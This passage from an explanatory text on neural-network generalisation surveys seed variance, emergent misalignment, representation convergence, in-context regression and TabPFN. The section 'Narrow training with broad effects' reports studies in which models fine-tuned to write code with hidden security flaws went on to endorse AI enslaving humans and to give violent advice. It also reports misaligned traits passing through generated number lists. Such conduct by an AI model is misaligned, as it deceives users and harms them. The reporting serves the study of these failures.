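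More recent experiments used modern transformers and many more runs. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a superficial rule based on word order. They then tested the networks on sentences where the two rules disagree. Networks with three layers scored around 70 per cent, so they followed neither rule consistently. With six layers, most of the 80 runs scored 100 per cent, but some scored 0. The six-layer networks applied one rule consistently, but the seed still influenced which one.

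Increasing model size also removed a difference between training runs in an experiment by Zhao and colleagues. They reset the last layers of two Qwen2.5 language models and retrained them on news text mixed with exam questions. Some runs of the model with half a billion weights never learned the multiple-choice format, but all runs of the model with 1.5 billion weights, trained on the same mixture, scored around or above chance.

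Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 small transformers on statements about distances and other geometric relations between 5,175 cities. They then fine-tuned each network to calculate angles between lines joining cities. Each fine-tuning example used four cities, either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, while the test questions mixed the two groups. The final pretraining losses were within 5 per cent of one another, but accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 7 to 50 per cent. Only two of the 27 runs with the lowest pretraining loss were among the 15 that generalised best.

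Yang and Park traced the difference to the networks' internal representations. They trained two poor networks to imitate the internal activity of a good one, and the poor networks reached 28 and 27 per cent after fine-tuning. Training them to imitate the good network's output probabilities instead left them at about 7 per cent. Copying internal activity also helped in Pythia language models with 160 and 410 million weights, but only when the activity came from the deeper layers.

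### Narrow training with broad effects

Pretraining the largest language models repeatedly would cost too much, but researchers can fine-tune one model in several ways and compare the results. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) report such experiments, first published in 2025, in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. On new coding requests, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time.

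The model's answers to questions unrelated to code also changed. It sometimes wrote that AI should enslave humans, or gave violent advice. A second model rated 20 per cent of its answers to eight selected questions as misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The rate for GPT-4.1 after fine-tuning was about 50 per cent. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment.

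They compared these models with three controls. One was trained on secure code, one on examples of complying with harmful requests, and one on the same insecure code but with a user who asked for it, for instance to teach a class. None of the controls showed similar broad misalignment. The classroom control is the most informative, because *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that models trained this way wrote insecure code about as often as the misaligned ones. A test of coding alone would not reveal how differently the two kinds of model answer other questions.

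However, the classroom control can still show misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found almost none in the GPT-4.1 version of this control on the usual questions, but found more on some of them when the surrounding text resembled the training prompts. The GPT-4o version showed no comparable increase.

Training on other narrow data has the same effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), incorrect advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance caused more misalignment than insecure code. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) measured misalignment rates of 26.8 per cent after training on medical advice, 34.5 per cent for finance and 27.3 per cent for sports, using 168 prompts from outside those subjects. Even lists of numbers can cause misalignment if a misaligned model generated them. *Language models transmit behavioural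 traits through hidden signals in data* reports that this happens even when numbers with bad associations, such as 666, are removed. According to Yang and Park, it happens only if the model that generated the data and the model trained on it started from the same base model, so the effect of the data depends on the initial weights.

The rates depend heavily on the questions and the model. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, note that the eight questions were chosen for interesting answers, and that the original rate was only 6 per cent on 48 questions fixed in advance. They reproduced the effect of insecure code in GPT-4o, but found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, which have 235 and 671 billion weights. Three others showed it with only one of two random seeds. With one seed, for example, Llama-3.1-70B scored 1.0 point out of ten lower on alignment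 than a copy trained on secure code, which was not a statistically significant difference. With the other, it scored 2.1 points lower. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found lower alignment after insecure-code training in all four models it tested, including the newer Qwen3.5 with 397 billion weights.

Models with a low training loss can therefore behave very differently on other data, although the loss is still informative once the training data and the starting model are fixed. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a lower loss on the narrow training data usually went with more misalignment on other questions. They also tried several learning-rate schedules for one model and data set, but found no run that behaved clearly better at a similar or lower loss.

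Researchers disagree about whether stopping training earlier would help avoid misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models had learned 93 per cent of the task on average at the last checkpoint before misalignment appeared. They counted a checkpoint as safe if it showed no statistically significant drop in alignment, a standard that can miss small or rare effects. Betley and colleagues also found that task learning and misalignment developed at different times, but the model's coding skill kept improving while misalignment grew, and they doubted that early stopping would be enough.

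*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the cause of emergent misalignment as still contested. One explanation is that training on insecure code strengthens an internal feature linked to a "toxic persona", which then affects answers on every subject. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) argues for starting instead from the data and from which prompts the base model already represents as similar. Both explanations have to account for why the model doesn't just learn to write insecure code and behave normally otherwise, which is possible in principle. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues cite earlier work in which the broadly misaligned solution was easier to reach and more stable than the narrow one, which suggests an implicit bias towards the broad solution.

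### Whether separately trained networks converge

If networks share such biases, their behaviour on unfamiliar inputs might be more predictable than the seed experiments suggest. Simplicity bias may be one such bias. The Platonic representation hypothesis is a stronger claim that as networks grow, they come to represent the world in the same way, even if they learn from different kinds of data, such as images and text.

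*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) says the evidence that networks converge is overwhelming, but finds no consensus on what they converge to. Training also looks stable across random seeds in ordinary language models. In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues trained 45 new Pythia models with up to 410 million weights. Runs of the same size developed in much the same way, apart from a few outliers.

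*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the predictions of these models directly. Early in training, models with different seeds became more alike as they learned how common each word is. They then grew apart as they began to use context, even though all of them were improving. Larger models slowly became more alike again, but the smallest did not. The models agreed most on frequent words, while on rare words they ended up less alike than before training.

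Some of the similarity between representations may also have little to do with learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights, using a standard similarity score from 0 to 1. Untrained models scored 0.864 and trained ones 0.612, which suggests that much of the similarity comes from a shared architecture. This objection is weaker for networks of very different design, but *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) summarises another criticism that applies to them, that part of the reported alignment may reflect chance correlations.

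Agreement on ordinary text is weak evidence about unusual inputs. Yang and Park's good and poor networks chose the same most likely next token 81 per cent of the time before any copying. Networks can also agree on a wrong answer. ReLU networks with different seeds may all fit the first second of the stone's fall and then continue in nearly the same straight line. Comparing them would not reveal the error, because it comes from a bias they share.

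### What a prediction would require

The function class and the training loss determine which predictors fit the data. To predict what a trained network will output on unfamiliar inputs, we also need to know its starting weights, including any effects of pretraining, and training details such as the step size, stopping time and order of the examples. If we know only how the random seed is drawn, we can at best predict the probability of each outcome.

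In the kernel regime, this information is enough to calculate the network's prediction at every input, and Xu and colleagues used the kernel formula to derive their straight lines. Predictions about pretrained transformers are much rougher. In Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues' experiments, a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning explained 20 to 50 per cent of the variation in alignment scores afterwards. Yang and Park used a simple test of networks' representations to try to identify good networks before fine-tuning. The top tenth on this test contained seven of the 15 best networks, compared with two in the tenth with the lowest loss.

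To judge whether a known output is right, we need either examples from the new conditions or an assumption about what stays the same between the training data and the new data, such as a physical law. A test set from the original source cannot supply either. D'Amour and colleagues therefore recommend testing directly for each behaviour that an application needs. Such tests cover only the conditions that someone thought to include. The usual questions, for example, would not have revealed the misaligned answers of the GPT-4.1 models trained on classroom requests.

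## One set of weights whose predictions depend on the prompt

A language model with fixed weights can give different answers to the same question, depending on what comes before it in the prompt. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a prompt that pairs "maison" with "house" and "chat" with "cat", and ends with "chien". The model continues with "dog". If the prompt had paired each French word with its number of letters, the right continuation would be 5.

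The model computes f(x, c; θ), where x is the new input and c, the context, is the rest of the prompt. With the weights fixed at θ̂, each context gives a different function of x. Training fits the weights, and the model then fits its predictions to each prompt without changing the weights. Researchers call this second fitting in-context learning.

The fifth classical assumption, that θ̂ determines how each input leads to a prediction, therefore fails when the input is only the question x. It holds if we treat the whole prompt as the input, because f is then a single fixed function. But the examples in the prompt serve as training data, and we could not determine from this description how many of them the model needs.

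### Fitting a regression inside the prompt

Garg and colleagues trained a transformer with 9.5 million weights only on linear regression problems, because the best possible prediction is known for these but not for ordinary text. For each prompt, they drew 20 coefficients and a series of inputs at random and computed the outcomes without noise. The transformer had to predict each outcome from the input-outcome pairs before it. After training it on 32 million such problems, they fixed the weights and tested it on problems with new coefficients.

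The transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always predicting zero has an error of 1. Ordinary least squares reaches zero error at 20 examples, when there are as many equations as unknown coefficients. With fewer than 20 examples, the transformer's predictions were close to those of the minimum-norm fit.

Memorising training problems cannot explain these results, because even the best match among the 32 million coefficient vectors used in training would give an error of about 0.2. A transformer trained with only 10,000 distinct vectors did about as well as the original, although the best match among those vectors would give an error of about 0.5.

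Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, added noise to the outcomes. The best method is then ridge regression, which minimises the squared errors plus λ times the sum of the squared coefficients. The best λ is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the coefficients. In the earlier example with the input (1, 2) and the outcome 5, ridge regression multiplies the minimum-norm coefficients by 5/(5 + λ). With λ = 1, the prediction at (2, 1) falls from 4 to 3.33. At every noise level tested, the transformer's predictions were closest to those of ridge regression with the best λ.

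Gradient descent from zero also finds the minimum-norm fit, but the transformer probably produces it for a different reason. The coefficients in its training problems were centred on zero, so small coefficients were the best guess. The problems used to train its weights would then determine which of the exact fits it produces.

### How the transformer computes the fit

One gradient step from zero on half the sum of squared errors, with step size η, gives the coefficients η·Σ yᵢxᵢ. The prediction at x is then

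η·Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x).

With η = 0.2 and the single example above, this is 0.2 · 5 · 4 = 4. A layer of linear attention, a simplified form of the transformer's main operation, can compute this kind of sum. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) found that a single trained layer made nearly the same predictions as one gradient step. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proved that one such layer can do no better than one gradient step.

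Deeper transformers improve their predictions faster than gradient descent does. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, compared the prediction after each layer with successive steps of standard methods. The best match was the iterative Newton method, which computes the matrix inverse in the least-squares formula. For a single number s, it improves an estimate m of 1/s by replacing it with 2m − sm². Each step squares the relative error 1 − sm, so six steps reduce an error of 0.9 to about 0.001. Gradient descent would need 63 steps to do the same if each one removed a tenth of the error. Each middle layer of the transformer made about as much progress as three Newton steps.

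Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, found an equally fast rule in transformers trained to fill in missing blocks of tables. But a transformer whose predictions resemble those of one algorithm may be using another. Fu and colleagues note that a variant of gradient descent can imitate Newton's method, and cite conflicting studies on whether large language models do anything like gradient descent in context.

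Akyürek and colleagues trained small networks to recover intermediate quantities from the activity of a trained transformer. These networks could recover the sum Σ yᵢxᵢ from about the seventh layer and the least-squares coefficients from about the twelfth. The transformer thus seems to hold a small parametric model whose coefficients are in its temporary activity, not in its weights.

### Recalling known tasks or solving new ones

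The transformer could also do well by recalling problems from training. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* by drawing every training problem from a fixed list of M tasks, each a vector of eight coefficients. A predictor that recalls these tasks then achieves the lowest possible training loss by averaging them, with more weight on those that fit the prompt.

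Suppose the list contains only the slopes 1 and 3, the noise has variance 0.25, and ten examples at x = 1 have an average outcome of 2.4. The recalling predictor estimates a slope of 3.00, because 3 fits the examples far better than 1 does. Ridge regression estimates 2.34. If the true slope is 2.4, more examples bring the ridge estimate closer to it, but the recalling predictor's estimate stays at 3.

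When trained on up to about 64 tasks, the transformer matched the recalling predictor and did badly on new tasks. As the number of tasks grew, it moved towards ridge regression. Training on more examples of each task made the transformer more like the recalling predictor below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, and more like ridge regression above it, even though recall would have given a lower training loss. A smaller transformer had a threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, so greater capacity favoured recall. Weight decay lowered the threshold.

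*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) examines how behaviour changes during training. With an intermediate number of tasks, transformers first behave like ridge regression and later recall the training tasks. The paper attributes this to the trade-off between loss and the learning coefficient described earlier, in which a more accurate but more complex solution becomes preferable once there is enough data. Its estimates of the learning coefficient support this explanation.

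Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turned a similar trade-off into a formula. After N training steps, the log odds in favour of recall are

γ·N^(1−α)·ΔL − C,

where ΔL is recall's advantage in training loss and C is a penalty for its extra complexity, which they estimated by compressing code and data for each method. With three fitted constants, the formula explained 97 per cent of the variation in the transformers' regression predictions. Wider networks had a lower penalty and recalled more. Wurgaft and colleagues also saw a slow drift towards recall even with many tasks, which contradicts Raventós and colleagues.

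Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, may explain the disagreement. They used random sequences in which each state depends only on the one before, with transition probabilities taken from a fixed list of K sets. When K is below a first threshold, the transformer learns to recall the list before it can learn the general method of counting transitions in the prompt. Song and Ye found a similar race in modular division. When K is between the first threshold and a second, the transformer learns the general method and later replaces it with recall. Above the second threshold, it apparently cannot store the list and keeps the general method. The claim that it never switches to recall is partly an extrapolation, because Gibson and colleagues inferred the second threshold from how the delay before recall grows with K.

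The variety of tasks matters as well as their number. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on regression tasks whose coefficient vectors lay within a certain angle of a fixed direction. When the angle was below about 120 degrees, the transformers did well only on tasks inside the training range. At larger angles, they solved tasks in every direction. With noisy outcomes, the change came at about 135 degrees. An ideal Bayesian predictor that took the training range as its prior could never estimate coefficients outside it. The transformers trained on the larger angles could, so they must have done better on unfamiliar tasks because they had not learned the training distribution exactly.

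### Attention as kernel smoothing

Attention is the step in which a transformer combines information from different positions in the prompt. From the activity at each position i, the trained weights compute a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ, and from the current position they compute a query q. The output is a weighted average of the values,

Σ wᵢvᵢ, with wᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ/√d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√d),

where d is the number of entries in a key.

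Kernel smoothing is a classical nonparametric method that predicts a weighted average of the training outcomes, with weights proportional to a similarity such as exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/(2h²)). The bandwidth h determines how quickly the weights fall with distance. As *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (2026) explains, attention is equivalent to kernel smoothing if all keys and queries have length 1. Then ‖q − k‖² = 2 − 2q·k, so the similarity is exp(q·k/h²) times a constant that cancels in the average. Setting h² = √d gives the attention formula.

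Suppose two flats of 40 and 60 square metres rent for 800 and 1,100. For a flat of 45 square metres, kernel smoothing with a bandwidth of 10 square metres gives the two rents weights of 0.73 and 0.27 and predicts 881, while the straight line through both points gives 875. For a flat of 80 square metres, the line gives 1,400, but no weighted average of the two rents can exceed 1,100. One averaging step over the outcomes therefore cannot reproduce least squares, so the regression transformers must combine several steps with other operations. Consistent with this, Akyürek and colleagues found that least squares matched their transformer much better than nearest-neighbour averages did.

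The predictor is nonparametric in that it keeps the examples themselves. Each new example adds keys and values to memory, while the number of weights stays the same. Linear attention leaves out the exponential and the division, so its output Σ vᵢ(kᵢ·q) equals (Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ)q. The sum in brackets is a matrix whose size does not depend on the number of examples. *Local Linear Attention* (2025) therefore treats linear attention as parametric regression and ordinary attention as nonparametric. *Lifelong In-Context Learning with Transformers Requires Parametric Forms of Attention* (2026) argues that a model that learns from its context indefinitely needs a fixed-size summary, because it cannot store an arbitrarily long context.

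Transformers resemble classical nonparametric methods but differ from them in two ways. First, the classical guarantees hold as the number of examples grows without limit, whereas a transformer can use only as many as fit in its context. Second, kernel smoothing typically measures similarity by the distance between inputs, while attention uses a measure that training has adapted to predicting outcomes, as *Supervised Learning with In-Context Prediction* (2025) points out. The neural tangent kernel of a very wide network, by contrast, is fixed before training. In a transformer, the finite list of weights specifies the kernel and the prompt supplies the data points.

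### Predicting from tables with TabPFN

TabPFN applies in-context learning to tables, such as patient records with a diagnosis to predict. In *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) trained it for two weeks on eight graphics cards, using about 100 million artificial tables generated from random networks of causes and effects. For a new table, TabPFN takes the labelled rows as context and predicts the missing labels in one pass, without changing its weights.

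Hollmann and colleagues compared TabPFN with conventional methods on 29 real classification tasks with up to 10,000 rows. On a scale from 0 for the worst method to 1 for the best, TabPFN averaged 0.939 with default settings, while CatBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees, averaged 0.752. Four hours of tuning raised CatBoost's average to 0.822. TabPFN took 2.8 seconds to beat a tuned combination of the strongest conventional methods.

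*Tabular foundation models for non-tabular tasks* (2026) tested a later version, TabPFN-3, on handwritten digits from MNIST, presented as rows of pixel values. The model classified 22.5 per cent of new digits correctly with one example of each digit in the context, and 98.6 per cent with 2,000 examples of each, using the same weights. A convolutional network trained on the same examples was more accurate.

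The newest version of TabPFN accepts up to a million rows. Prior Labs, the company behind the model, reports in *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) that it ranked first on several benchmarks. On one of them, tuned conventional networks still did better on very large tables and on tables where the test rows came from a later period or from a new group, such as another hospital. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* reports no advantage for these models over older methods in its medical setting. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) found that fine-tuning that version on real tables improved it further.

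### Retrieval and test-time training

A context can hold only a limited amount of text, so retrieval keeps documents in a separate store, searches it for passages related to the question and adds them to the prompt. The search is often a nearest-neighbour search over numerical summaries of the passages. The complete predictor then consists of the weights, the store and the search method. Adding a document can change its answers without any training, so the predictor can keep growing with the data. But if the search misses the relevant passage, the model has to rely on what its weights contain.

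Test-time training does change the weights. Before answering, the system takes gradient steps on the examples in the prompt or on related data, and it usually discards the changes afterwards. The prediction is f(x, c; θ̂ + Δ), where the change Δ depends on the context c. The number of weights stays fixed, but their values differ from one task to the next.

### What the weights still limit

The number of weights in a model determines neither how many examples a prompt must contain nor how much data the model can use. Garg and colleagues' transformer had 9.5 million weights but needed about 20 examples, because the problems had 20 coefficients. According to Prior Labs, the first TabPFN had 26 million weights and handled 1,000 rows, while the second used 7 million for classification and handled 10,000.

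The number of weights limits what a model can contribute without the prompt, such as obscure facts or a list of known tasks. The arrangement of the weights limits what the model can calculate in one pass. In Akyürek and colleagues' experiments, transformers with one layer behaved most like a single gradient step, those with two to four layers like ridge regression, and those with eight or more like least squares. Trained models may not need all their depth, though. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), a version of TabPFN-3 with half of its 24 blocks simplified scored within 0.003 of the full model on each of eight medical data sets.

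Compression bounds still apply if each training prompt counts as one example. Suppose Garg and colleagues' transformer kept its accuracy at 4 bits per weight. Its weights would then take 38 million bits, or about 1.2 bits for each of the 32 million training problems. If we cap the loss and treat the problems as independent draws from one source, the earlier formula would limit the generalisation gap to at most 64 per cent of the range of the loss. The bound would limit the average error over new problems, but not the error on a particular prompt, which may contain too few examples or misleading ones.
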